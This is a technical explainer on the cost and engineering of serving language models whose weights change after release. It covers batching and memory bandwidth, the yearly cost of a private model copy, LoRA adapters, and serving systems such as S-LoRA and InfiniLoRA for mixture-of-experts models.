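# Engineering and cost barriers to serving continually updated frontier models

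## Why deployed models have fixed weights, and what it would take to change them

A large language model's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. When training ends, the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of all the weights), tests it, and copies it to the machines that answer users. The weights then stay fixed until the next release, so a user's correction doesn't change them and the model can make the same mistake again. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that some chatbots appear to remember people only because the product keeps notes in a separate database and looks them up. Post-release learning in the strict sense would change the weights themselves based on use.

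Transformer gives two reasons for leaving a deployed model's weights fixed. Hostile users could easily teach a model that learned from every conversation to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates. Developers who want to update a model can continue training from the existing checkpoint and mix in some older data, so the article overstates the difficulty when it claims they must retrain the model on everything it already learned plus the new material. The article itself describes this kind of blending later on. A less obvious reason to keep the weights fixed is that providers can serve these models cheaply only because very many people use the same weights at the same time.

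### How one set of weights serves many people

To answer requests, a provider loads the model's weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that run the model. The model processes the user's prompt all at once, then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the network, and the GPU has to fetch weights from its memory on every pass. For a single user, the arithmetic takes much less time than the fetching, so generation speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data.

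Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stores each in 4 bits, and uses all of them for every token. The hardware must then read 0.5 TB per token. NVIDIA's GB200 GPU can read 8 TB a second, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Four of these GPUs together would need about 16 milliseconds to read the weights once, which limits the speed to 64 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is.

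Batching makes this affordable. Once the GPU has fetched a block of weights, it can apply them to one user's request or to fifty before fetching the next block. *ShuntServe* (2026), a paper on serving models cheaply, notes that the time per token therefore grows very little as the batch grows. Its system picks the largest batch that fits in memory.

The KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text a model has already read in a session, limits how many users fit in GPU memory. Each user needs a separate cache. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on GPU memory, reports that DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese open model, has 670 GB of weights and needs 1 GB of cache per user for a session of 32,000 tokens. A hundred such users would need 770 GB if they shared one set of weights, and 67,100 GB if each had a private set.

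Larger batches raise a GPU's total throughput but slow the output each user sees. In SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4*, a benchmark of the same model, going from 4 to 128 simultaneous requests raised the throughput of each GPU from 907 to 5,145 tokens a second, while the speed for each user fell from 108 to 19. Throughput rose less than sixfold even though the number of requests rose 32-fold. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) attributes this flattening to memory bandwidth, which remains the bottleneck even in large batches. A provider therefore has to balance throughput against speed for each user, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated how fast several popular models can run at a given cost per token.

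Layers in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. This lowers the cost of serving a single user, because the GPU reads only the experts in use, but users in a batch may need different experts and so share fewer of those reads. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, in which each token draws six experts from a pool of 256 and also uses two that every token shares. If tokens drew at random, a batch of 32 would use about 136 of the 256, or 4.3 expert reads per user, a small saving from the 6 needed for a user alone. A batch of 200 would use nearly all of them, or 1.3 reads per user. Real tokens do not draw at random, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest why large MoE models do best with hundreds of requests at once.

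### Four things that people call learning

Discussions of continual learning often run together four arrangements that differ a great deal in cost.

In a shared update, the developer trains the model on data gathered from use and replaces the checkpoint for all users. Serving costs no more than before, since there is still only one set of weights to read. Updates can also be frequent; the code editor Cursor has released a new shared checkpoint every five hours. But shared updates are poorly suited to anything private or specific to one customer, because the model may repeat it to other customers.

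A company or hospital could have its own adapter, a small set of weights trained on its material and added to the shared base model, which stays unchanged. All its staff would use the same adapter. Together they supply a fair amount of training data, and the organisation has a motive and some capacity to check that the adapter works.

An adapter per user is technically the same thing, but the economics are different. Each user produces little data and leaves the adapter idle for most of the day, and a service with millions of users would have millions of versions that nobody has checked.

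Storing memory as text doesn't change the model's weights. The system saves facts or past conversations and adds them to the prompt when they seem relevant. People can read, correct or delete these notes. However, the notes take up room in the prompt, and therefore in the KV cache, each time the system uses them, and the model's skills remain as they were at release.

### What a private copy would cost

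The most direct way to let a model learn from one person would be to train a full copy of it for that person. Inkling shows what serving that copy would cost, not counting training.

The model has 975 billion parameters (another word for weights), of which 41 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits each, they would take up 488 GB. The 4-bit checkpoint takes up about 592 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4*, because only the routed experts use 4 bits and the rest stays at 16. The team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, reports running it on four GB200 GPUs, which together hold 744 GB and leave about 150 GB for caches and working space. Each user gets 140 tokens a second, or 380 with speculative decoding, in which small add-on layers predict several tokens ahead and the main model checks the predictions in one pass.

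In June 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave listed this set of four GPUs at $42.00 an hour, the same price as in the January copy of its *Instance Pricing*. At that rate, one person's private copy costs $367,920 a year (8,760 hours). The table compares that with the cost at lower assumed prices and with the bill if 300 people share the machine.

| Price assumption | Per GPU-hour | One user, per year | 300 users, each per year |
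|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, list price | $10.50 | $367,920 | $1,226 |
| CoreWeave, maximum discount for committed use (60%) | $4.20 | $147,168 | $491 |
| SemiAnalysis, retail estimate | $4.00 | $140,160 | $467 |
| SemiAnalysis, cost to a large owner | $1.86 | $65,174 | $217 |

Three hundred people per machine looks like the right order of magnitude, because they do not all use the model at the same moment. If each keeps the model generating for an hour a day, the machine has 12 or 13 requests in progress on average, and perhaps two or three times as many at busy hours. The cloud company Lambda ran Inkling with 32 simultaneous requests and still gave each about 76 to 78 tokens a second. Lambda used eight B200 GPUs, which are closely related to the GB200, so a machine with four GPUs would probably be slower at busy hours.

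Much larger batches lower the cost per token further. For the Kimi K2 family, open models with a trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis puts the cost on GB200 hardware at $0.70 per million tokens with about 27 requests in progress and $0.06 with about 1,200, but each user's speed drops from 141 to 64 tokens a second.

The cost gap narrows for software agents that work around the clock, since they leave no idle hours for others to fill. In NVIDIA's test with long agentic sessions, eight of the newer GB300 GPUs held two copies of Inkling and ran 20 sessions at once, or ten per copy. For work like that, a private copy costs roughly ten times as much as a shared one, or somewhat more if the machines could have run more sessions. That is steep, but a business might conceivably pay it for a valuable agent.

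On the table's figures, a firm with 300 regular users could keep a full private copy for about $1,200 per user at list price, which many software budgets could cover. An individual would have to pay the whole cost, which is as much as a highly paid employee costs.

Waiting for cheaper GPUs may not reduce costs, at least in the short run. In autumn 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that B200 rental prices had risen 120% since January, citing figures compiled by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

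### The adapter as a way out

An adapter avoids the private copy by storing only the difference from the base model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W in the base model, with h rows and d columns, which turns an input x into an output xW. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A with h rows and r columns and B with r rows and d columns, so that the output becomes

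y = xW + xAB

The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than h or d. Training changes A and B and leaves W alone.

The full matrix has h × d parameters and the adapter has r × (h + d). With h = d = 8,192 and a rank of 16, the full matrix has 67,108,864 parameters and the adapter has 262,144, a ratio of 256 to 1. LoRA is typically applied to four matrices in each layer, all part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. If all four are square and of this size, the adapter has 1,048,576 parameters per layer, which take up about 2 MB at 16 bits each. A model with 80 such layers needs an adapter of about 170 MB, while a full copy of a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

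Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) note in *S-LoRA* that the original LoRA method computes AB once and adds it to W. The resulting matrix is the same size as W and adds no work per token, so this is a good choice for a single customer. With many customers, it brings back the problem of the private copy, because each customer has a different full-size matrix and their requests can no longer share a batch. If the server instead keeps W separate from each customer's A and B, it can compute xW for everyone in one batch and then add each customer's xAB, which takes far less computation than xW. Systems that serve thousands of adapters from one base model use this approach.

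How much an adapter can learn is less settled. Sheng and colleagues say LoRA can match full training, while Transformer says it suits small updates but cannot handle larger changes in skill. These claims may be compatible, because the product AB can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions, which could be enough for a house style or a narrow task but too few for a new profession.

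### What stands in the way

Five barriers come up again and again, and they do not weigh equally on the different kinds of learning.

The Inkling example illustrates the barrier of memory and serving cost. Each additional version of the weights takes up GPU memory and splits users into smaller batches. Adapters reduce the problem, but they still occupy memory that could hold KV caches, and each adds some computation.

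Each new checkpoint must also be copied from the training machines to every serving machine, and the servers must switch to it without interrupting active sessions. Any KV cache computed with the old weights does not match the new ones, so the server must either recompute it or keep running the old version for a while.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a network trains on new material. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one can damage another. Even if the loss from each update is negligible, it could add up to a serious loss over a hundred updates.

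Regression testing means checking that an update has not made the model worse at something it could already do. People use these models for almost anything, so no set of tests covers everything that might have broken. If customers have their own versions, the amount of testing also grows with the number of versions.

Before releasing a model, a developer reviews its safety by evaluating dangerous capabilities, misuse safeguards and alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues what its developers intend). The review applies to one checkpoint, and its findings may not hold after the weights change. If reviewing an update takes longer than training it, review time limits how often the weights can change.

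## S-LoRA: thousands of customised models on one shared base

By late 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, but there was little work on how one machine could serve many of them at once. Merging each customer's adapter into the base requires a full copy of the model per customer. The LoRA paper had proposed avoiding the copies by subtracting one customer's AB from the weights and adding the next customer's in the same memory. But then every request in a batch has to come from the same customer, and the GPU sits partly idle while the weights are switched.

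Sheng and colleagues compared this kind of swapping with computing each customer's xAB separately. Swapping was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, so their system, S-LoRA, leaves the base weights unchanged.

### How the system works

S-LoRA batches xW across all users and adds each user's xAB separately. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the adapters can't be part of the single large multiplication because each request needs different matrices. The extra memory reads can matter more than the extra arithmetic, because each adapter serves only its own user. A rank-64 adapter on the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 134 MB at 16 bits. With thirty users, each using a different adapter of this size, the GPU reads 4 GB of adapter weights per token on top of roughly 14 GB for the base. At rank 8, the adapters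 add only half a gigabyte.

S-LoRA stores the adapters in main memory, which is attached to the CPU and is larger and cheaper than GPU memory. It copies to the GPU only the adapters that the running batch needs. GPU memory limits the size of the batch, so it also limits how many adapters can be active. On the smallest GPU that Sheng and colleagues used, which had 24 GB of memory, a batch held at most 30 requests, and so at most 30 adapters, whether main memory held 50 adapters or 2,000.

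Requests join and leave the batch at every token, so adapters and KV caches of different sizes keep moving in and out of GPU memory and leave gaps. S-LoRA handles this with unified paging, an extension of a method vLLM already used for KV caches. It divides the free memory into small pages, each big enough for one vector of length H, the width of the model. In each layer, the KV cache stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, and each takes one page. Each thin matrix of an adapter with rank r takes r pages. Adapters and KV caches can share one pool, and an adapter's pages don't have to be next to each other.

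This also makes it easy to compare the memory that adapters and conversations use. An adapter on four square matrices has eight thin matrices per layer, or 8r pages, while a token needs two. So the adapter displaces 4r tokens of KV cache, which is 32 tokens at rank 8 and 256 at rank 64, no more than a short exchange with a chatbot. The same adapter displaces more tokens in models that compress their KV cache, as many newer ones do.

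While the GPU works on the current batch, S-LoRA checks the queue and fetches the adapters that the next batch will need, which hides the time it takes to copy them. It also needs its own kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU), because standard routines would pad every adapter to the largest rank and every prompt to the longest length. One kernel handles prompts, where each request has many tokens, and another handles generation, where each has one. The generation kernel builds on early code from Punica, a project Lequn Chen and colleagues developed at about the same time. Punica's kernel also lets a single GPU operation serve requests that use different adapters.

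Large models need several GPUs, each of which holds a slice of every matrix and exchanges partial results with the others. S-LoRA slices the adapters to match, so the GPUs exchange mostly short vectors whose length is the adapter's rank, r, and combine the last exchange with one the base model already needs. For N GPUs, T tokens and a model of width h, the GPUs exchange 2(N−1)Th/N numbers for each attention layer of the base model, and the adapters add 5(N−1)Tr/N. The adapters therefore increase communication in that layer by a fraction 5r/(2h), or about 2% for rank 64 and a width of 8,192.

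### What the tests found

Sheng and colleagues tested S-LoRA on Meta's Llama models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with adapters of rank 8 to 64. They used NVIDIA GPUs, ranging from one 24 GB A10G to several 80 GB A100s, on machines with 64 to 670 GB of main memory. Most of the traffic was synthetic. The synthetic runs lasted five minutes, used prompts and replies of 8 to 512 tokens, and sent many more requests to some adapters than to others.

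The S-LoRA paper compares the system with two alternatives. The first was a server built on PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training and running adapters, which handled one adapter per batch. The second was vLLM, which did not support adapters at the time, so each adapter was merged into its own copy of the model and the copies ran side by side on one GPU. The table gives requests per second on a single 80 GB A100.

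| Model and ranks | Adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM, merged copies | PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, rank 8 | 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| | 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| | 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not run |
| | 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not run |
| Llama 7B, ranks 8 to 64 | 5 | 7.48 | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| | 100 | 7.29 | out of memory | 0.24 |
| | 1,000 | 6.69 | out of memory | not run |
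| | 2,000 | 6.71 | out of memory | not run |
| Llama 13B, ranks 16 to 64 | 2 | 4.49 | 3.83 | 0.54 |
| | 100 | 4.28 | out of memory | 0.13 |
| | 1,000 | 3.96 | out of memory | not run |

S-LoRA's best-known results, up to 4 times the throughput of vLLM and up to 30 times that of PEFT, are accurate but not the most useful ones here. In the vLLM comparison, five copies of a 7B model fill about 70 of the GPU's 80 GB, leaving little room for KV caches, so the batches are tiny. With two copies of the 13B model, S-LoRA's lead was only 17%. The PEFT server was slow for reasons that have little to do with adapters, such as making short requests wait for long ones. In a separate test, the PEFT server handled 0.26 requests a second with one adapter and 0.17 with 200.

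S-LoRA's own throughput falls only slightly as the number of adapters grows, which matters more for post-release learning. Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 reduced throughput by 5% at rank 8 and by 10% with mixed ranks. Throughput barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 adapters because the number of active adapters stayed about the same. The table has no row for the plain base model, so it doesn't show how much the first few adapters reduce throughput.

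A test with real traffic gave a similar pattern, but it used only about 26 adapters, and its request logs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out different models. Evidence on bigger models is limited, since the 30B model was tested with 10 to 100 adapters and the 70B model with ten.

### A public trial with 25 adapters

In 2024 Predibase, a company that offered fine-tuning as a service, opened a public website based on this idea. *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site served 25 tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from one 80 GB A100. The site's server program, LoRAX, loads an adapter when a request first needs it, batches requests for different adapters together, and moves idle adapters to main memory and then to disk.

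One test isolated the delay from switching adapters by limiting each request to one token in and one token out. The average request took 192 milliseconds with a single user on the plain base model, and 199 milliseconds with 100 users spread over 25 adapters. This is a mild test, because 25 small adapters fit easily in GPU memory and don't have to be moved once loaded.

The project also gives some evidence about how much an adapter can learn. Predibase trained rank-8 adapters for 31 tasks on ten small models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best adapter for each task averaged 0.756, compared with 0.661 for the mid-2023 GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored much higher on Python coding (0.83 against 0.43) and on a broad exam of general knowledge. This fits the suspicion that a low rank is enough for narrow tasks but too little for broad ones, although models this small would probably have struggled with broad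 tasks however they were trained.

### Production traffic

Real services strain S-LoRA's design more than a five-minute synthetic run does, partly because adapters take time to load. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *CARASERVE*, put 512 rank-64 adapters on a Llama 7B server and spread requests among them as unevenly as in a cloud service's logs. Waiting for adapters to load took up 10% of the average request's time at three requests a second and 20% at nine. One load takes only a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds, but every new arrival pauses generation for the rest of the batch, so a long reply is paused many times. S-LoRA's prefetching should hide some of this delay, but it only works for requests that wait in the queue, not for those that start as soon as they arrive. CaraServe instead runs a new adapter on the CPU until the GPU has loaded it, which made requests up to 1.4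 times faster than under S-LoRA.

A second difficulty is that customers choose different ranks. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that when rank-8 and rank-128 adapters shared a server, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token was 84% longer for rank-8 requests than on a server handling the same load at rank 8 only. They attribute this to the kernels of both Punica and S-LoRA, whose speed, they argue, depends on the highest rank in the batch. The CaraServe measurements by Li and colleagues support this for Punica, but show that S-LoRA's generation speed depends on the average rank. The 84% increase does not settle the disagreement about S-LoRA, because a rank-128 adapter takes 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 one to process a 2,000-token prompt, and rank-8 requests can wait behind rank-128 ones whichever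 kernel is used.

Jaiswal and colleagues also looked at a week of traffic in October 2025 at a large, unnamed company with over a thousand adapters in production. For one popular base model in one region, the five busiest adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%. A provider can merge each of those five into a separate copy of the base, keep those copies busy, and use S-LoRA's approach for the rest.

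Their own system, LoraServe, groups adapters of similar rank on the same servers and moves them as demand shifts. In tests based on the company's traffic, it handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA with randomly placed adapters, or the same number with half the GPUs. The tests mostly used Llama 7B, and their 50 to 200 adapters came from splitting the traffic of five real ones.

This helps organisations, because traffic concentrated on a few adapters keeps the number of active adapters low. But the benefit probably doesn't extend to individuals. If every user has their own adapter, no adapter is much busier than another, and a batch of 200 requests may well need close to 200 adapters.

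In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to that situation. They kept the batch at 256 requests in vLLM, which by then supported adapters, and raised the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The time per token rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a 3B Llama model and from 36 to 80 on Mistral-7B, so each user's speed fell by more than half and the cost per token more than doubled. Some of the slowdown was software waste, because vLLM's kernel set aside enough GPU work for each adapter to handle the whole batch. An adapter with ten requests got sixteen blocks of work when it needed one. Fixing this cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%, which leaves most of the slowdown in place.

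LoRazor also drops the adapter partway through a reply and lets the base model finish. This can work because the KV cache from the prompt still carries the adapter's influence. Together the two changes raised request throughput by up to 3 times, with an average relative accuracy loss of 2.9%. But the results vary a lot by task. On medical exam questions, the 3B model lost 0.6 points when the adapter was dropped after one token, while dropping it early hurt accuracy more on school mathematics. A user who has taught the model a writing style would presumably want to keep the adapter on until the end of the reply.

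Even without these fixes, the cost per token only doubles, whereas the private copy of Inkling cost 300 times as much as a shared one.

### Compressing a collection of adapters

Smaller adapters would ease both the loading and the reading. In *Compress then Serve*, Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compress a collection of adapters together. They approximate each adapter's product AB by UΣV, where all adapters in a group share U and V, and only the small matrix Σ is specific to each adapter. U and V stay on the GPU permanently. For a square weight matrix of width 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, while a 16-by-16 Σ has 256.

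This works better the more the adapters have in common. If n adapters are unrelated, a shared basis of rank r can capture at most r²/n of their content (measured by the squared size of the matrices), which is about a quarter for a thousand adapters at rank 16. The method therefore sorts large collections into groups of similar adapters. The models also tolerate a surprising amount of error. On a thousand adapters for Mistral-7B, Gabrielsson and colleagues lost about 60% of the content by this measure but kept 99% of the performance.

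In a test with more than a thousand adapters, compression raised throughput 1.6-fold, to 80% of the throughput with a single adapter. The test limited the GPU to 40% of its memory, and each request asked for only ten tokens. Loading adapters is a large part of the work under those conditions, so a service with long replies would probably gain less.

Joint compression is less suited to adapters that keep learning, because a new adapter has no Σ yet and the server runs it uncompressed until a background job compresses the collection again. An adapter that changed every night would count as new each time. A server could perhaps fit a new Σ to the existing U and V, which is much less work, but this would work only if the adapter's latest changes resemble what the group already contains.

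*LoRAForge* (Li and Voigt, 2026) compresses each adapter separately instead of using a shared basis. It keeps only each adapter's strongest directions and allocates a common memory budget where it preserves the most. On 85 adapters for Qwen and Llama models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, it kept about 7.7% of the parameters and lost at most 1.2 points out of 100 on average. Throughput rose 1.6-fold on an AMD GPU and 1.9-fold on an NVIDIA one. These results suggest that people train adapters at much higher ranks than their tasks need. Compression could therefore lower the cost of serving, but the finding casts some doubt on the idea that current adapters already learn as much as their size allows.

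### How far the result carries

For dense models, which use all their weights for every token, S-LoRA and its successors have largely solved the problem of serving many adapters from one base model. A provider can store thousands of adapters with little loss of throughput if only a few dozen are active at once. Serving costs rise with the number of active adapters and their rank, and much less with the number stored. Organisations with their own adapters fit these conditions well. Individual users fit them less well, but the penalty on small models is a factor of about two, and the software is still improving.

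It is less clear that the same holds for frontier models. Jaiswal and colleagues found that raising the adapter rank slowed a larger model more, even though adapters shrink relative to the base as models get wider, which should make their arithmetic a smaller share of the total. With the model split across eight GPUs, using rank 128 instead of rank 8 lengthened the wait for the first token by 20% on Llama 7B and by up to 45% on Llama 70B. They attribute this to larger adapter matrices in more layers, which add computation and data movement.

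Storage also becomes significant for large models. If an adapter is 1% of the model's size, as a rule of thumb, then an adapter for a 200-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up 2 GB. The largest machine Sheng and colleagues used had 670 GB of main memory, which would hold about 335 such adapters, so storing thousands would require several servers.

The adapters in these experiments also mostly left the feed-forward layers unchanged, and those layers hold most of a model's weights. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) examines adapters that do change these layers in mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers consist of many experts that may each need a separate adapter.

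## InfiniLoRA: why mixture-of-experts models make adapters expensive again

A feed-forward layer in a dense model usually has three weight matrices, so a LoRA adapter for it has three pairs of thin matrices. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert has three weight matrices, so an adapter that modifies them all needs three pairs per expert, or 384 pairs in a layer with 128 experts. Each token uses only a few experts, but the next token may use others, so the server has to keep the whole adapter in GPU memory.

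A model with more experts is also larger, so the number of experts alone doesn't explain why the adapter grows relative to its base. The width of each expert does. For a matrix with h rows and d columns, the share that a rank-r adapter adds is

r(h + d) / hd = r/h + r/d

Llama3-70B, a dense model, has feed-forward matrices of 8,192 by 28,672, and a rank-64 adapter adds 1% to their parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, divides each feed-forward layer into 128 experts with matrices of 2,048 by 768, so an adapter of the same rank adds 11.5%.

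In *InfiniLoRA*, Hongyu Chen and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions list the sizes of rank-64 adapters for six models. The shares in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Experts per layer | Base model (GB) | One adapter (GB) | Share of base | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | dense | 16 | 0.21 | 1.3% | 474 |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 65 | 0.70 | 1.1% | 142 |
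| Llama3-70B | dense | 140 | 1.05 | 0.8% | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 40 | 1.58 | 4.0% | 63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 | 1.69 | 1.8% | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 60 | 6.18 | 10.3% | 16 |

Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and they are wide, so its adapter stays below 2% of the base model's size. The Qwen3-30B-A3B adapter is nearly six times as large as the one for Llama3-70B, although the model itself is less than half the size. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs 0.09 GB of KV cache per 1,024 tokens, so one adapter uses memory that could hold the cache for about 70,000 tokens. A Llama3-70B adapter takes the space of about 3,500 tokens, and the rank-64 attention adapters in S-LoRA's tests each took the space of 256.

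### When the adapters do not fit

Chen and colleagues tested S-LoRA's method on Mixtral 8x7B, using the version now included in vLLM. They ran four copies of the model, each on two 96 GB NVIDIA GPUs, with 256 adapters. The busiest tenth of the adapters received about three-quarters of the requests. The target was to return the first token within 0.25 seconds for 95% of requests, not counting the time to process the prompt.

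InfiniLoRA varied the share of adapters that fitted in GPU memory from 10% to 50%. At the low end, the 95th-percentile wait reached hundreds of seconds. The runs seem to have lasted about 300 seconds, so the queue must have kept growing, and the exact figure mostly reflects the length of the test. Much of the hardware's capacity went unused because batches stayed small. A request can't join the batch until its adapter is in memory, and the server can't remove an adapter that is still in use to make room.

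Giving each customer a separate adapter would be harder still. At the company that Jaiswal and colleagues studied, the adapters support hundreds of products with millions of customers, so one adapter can serve many people. If each customer had their own, far more adapters would have to share the same memory.

Adding more copies of the model helps little, because each copy needs its own base weights. Two of these GPUs have 192 GB of memory between them. Mixtral's weights take up 94 GB and KV caches need much of the rest, which left room for about 25 adapters in Chen and colleagues' setup. Eight such pairs would hold only about 200. When they tried eight pairs with 512 adapters, the wait for the first token soon exceeded the limit as the load rose.

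Spreading each copy over four GPUs instead of two halves the number of copies and frees memory for adapters. But more GPUs then have to exchange partial results for every token, and they need larger batches to stay busy. In the same test, four copies on four GPUs each had lower throughput and noticeably slower generation than eight copies on two GPUs each.

### A separate server for adapters

InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to a separate group of GPUs, the LoRA server, and leaves only base weights and KV caches on the other machines. At each expert layer, a machine running the base model sends the LoRA server its activations, the vectors x that enter the experts. The LoRA server computes xAB with each user's adapter while the base-model machine computes xW, then sends back the result to be added to xW. This exchange happens twice per layer, because an expert's third matrix takes the combined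 output of the first two as its input.

Sending data across a network in the middle of every layer takes time, but it can overlap with reading the experts' weights from memory. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight experts, matrices of 4,096 by 16,384, and a batch of 128 requests that each use two experts. At two bytes per number, the GPU has to read 1.07 GB of weights, which takes about 270 microseconds at 4 TB a second. The activations total only 10.5 MB, and sending them takes about 210 microseconds at 50 GB a second.

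That margin is thin, and it leaves out the adapter computation and the fixed delay of each message. With Mixtral on eight server GPUs, receiving, computing and returning the adapter results took 494 microseconds in the best arrangement, compared with 492 for the base experts. With a batch of 256, the times were 846 and 763 microseconds, so the overlap could no longer hide all of the adapter time.

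The best arrangement uses two groups of four GPUs. The groups handle alternate layers, and each group splits a layer's adapters by expert across its four GPUs. One group can then serve one copy of the model while the other serves a second copy. The GPUs write directly into each other's memory, which for a 4 MB message was 2.63 times faster than having the receiver fetch it. If the LoRA server doesn't yet hold an adapter, it loads the adapter's first layers and starts computing while the rest arrive.

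Chen and colleagues' main comparison used up to sixteen GPUs, five MoE models and usually 512 adapters. InfiniLoRA and S-LoRA had the same number of GPUs, but InfiniLoRA typically gave eight of them to the LoRA server. Both systems had to keep the 95th-percentile wait for the first token under 0.25 seconds and the average time for each later token under 0.1 seconds. Within those limits, InfiniLoRA handled 3.05 times as many requests per second as S-LoRA. The abstract and results section give this figure as the average over the five models, but the introduction says "up to 3.05×".

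S-LoRA gave adapters half of the memory left after loading the base model. When that share was reduced to 40%, InfiniLoRA's lead over S-LoRA grew to 4.56 times. An S-LoRA variant that was given the length of every reply in advance and ran the shortest first did little better than ordinary S-LoRA.

Total throughput rose by only 7.3% on average, so most of the gain is in shorter queues. A provider whose users can wait would save little per token.

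The separate server also accounts for less of the improvement than the headline result suggests. In a smaller test with Mixtral, moving the adapters to it without other changes raised the 95th-percentile wait from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds. Overlapping, layer-by-layer loading and faster kernels then cut the wait about elevenfold, even though the LoRA server held only slightly more adapters than S-LoRA (104 versus 100). S-LoRA might have benefited from some of those improvements too.

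A LoRA server can also run out of room for adapters. Waits rose sharply once six copies of Mixtral shared a four-GPU server, because their users together needed more adapters than it could hold.

### Making the adapters smaller

The adapter for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 6 GB because every expert gets rank 64, which may be far more than it needs. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments on when LoRA matches full training, divides the rank by the number of experts each token uses. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight, so a total rank of 64 becomes rank 8 per expert. The adapter shrinks to 0.77 GB, or 1.3% of the base model's size, and 100 GB holds about 129 such adapters, more than it holds of Llama3-70B's. Much of the problem InfiniLoRA addresses would disappear at this rank. Chen and colleagues used rank 32 when they tested this model.

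Rank-1 adapters are even smaller. *MinT* (2026), Mind Lab's paper on a system for training and serving adapters, reports that a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-30B takes up 1.69 GB, so a rank-1 adapter should take up about 0.11 GB.

Experts could also share some of their thin matrices. All the experts in a layer take the same 2,048-wide vector as input and produce outputs of that width. If they shared the thin matrices on the 2,048-wide side and kept separate ones only on the 768-wide side, the rank-64 adapter would shrink from 6.18 GB to about 1.7 GB. Thinking Machines Lab lists which way to apply LoRA to MoE layers as an open question, so it is hard to say how much less the adapter would learn.

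Quantising an adapter, by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, would cut it to a quarter of its size. The LoRAForge results in the previous section suggest that adapters may have plenty of room for compression.

Adapting only the attention layers, and not the experts, saves the most memory. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attention-only adapter takes about 0.1 GB at rank 64, roughly a sixtieth of the size of the full adapter. But adapters work less well on attention layers than on feed-forward layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab found that an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters learned less than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million. Attention-only adapters also did worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and adapting attention as well as the feed-forward layers brought no further benefit. Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, a guide for users of its training service, also recommends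 adapting the feed-forward and MoE layers.

### How much a small adapter can learn

Shrinking an adapter is only worthwhile if it can still hold what a user or company wants to teach it. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this capacity in bits. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. If a model with the adapter can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must store the other 404.

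On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full training. Feed-forward adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B they stored more than four times as much, but the attention adapter there was sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Capacity rose slightly faster than rank, so larger adapters also stored more per parameter. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports instead that lower ranks can be more efficient per parameter. It kept the training data fixed while raising the rank, so the larger adapters may have had unused capacity.

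Ordinary fine-tuning data is less demanding than random tokens. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets of instructions and worked reasoning. High-rank adapters learned about as well as full training. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full training, and a higher rank did not fix that.

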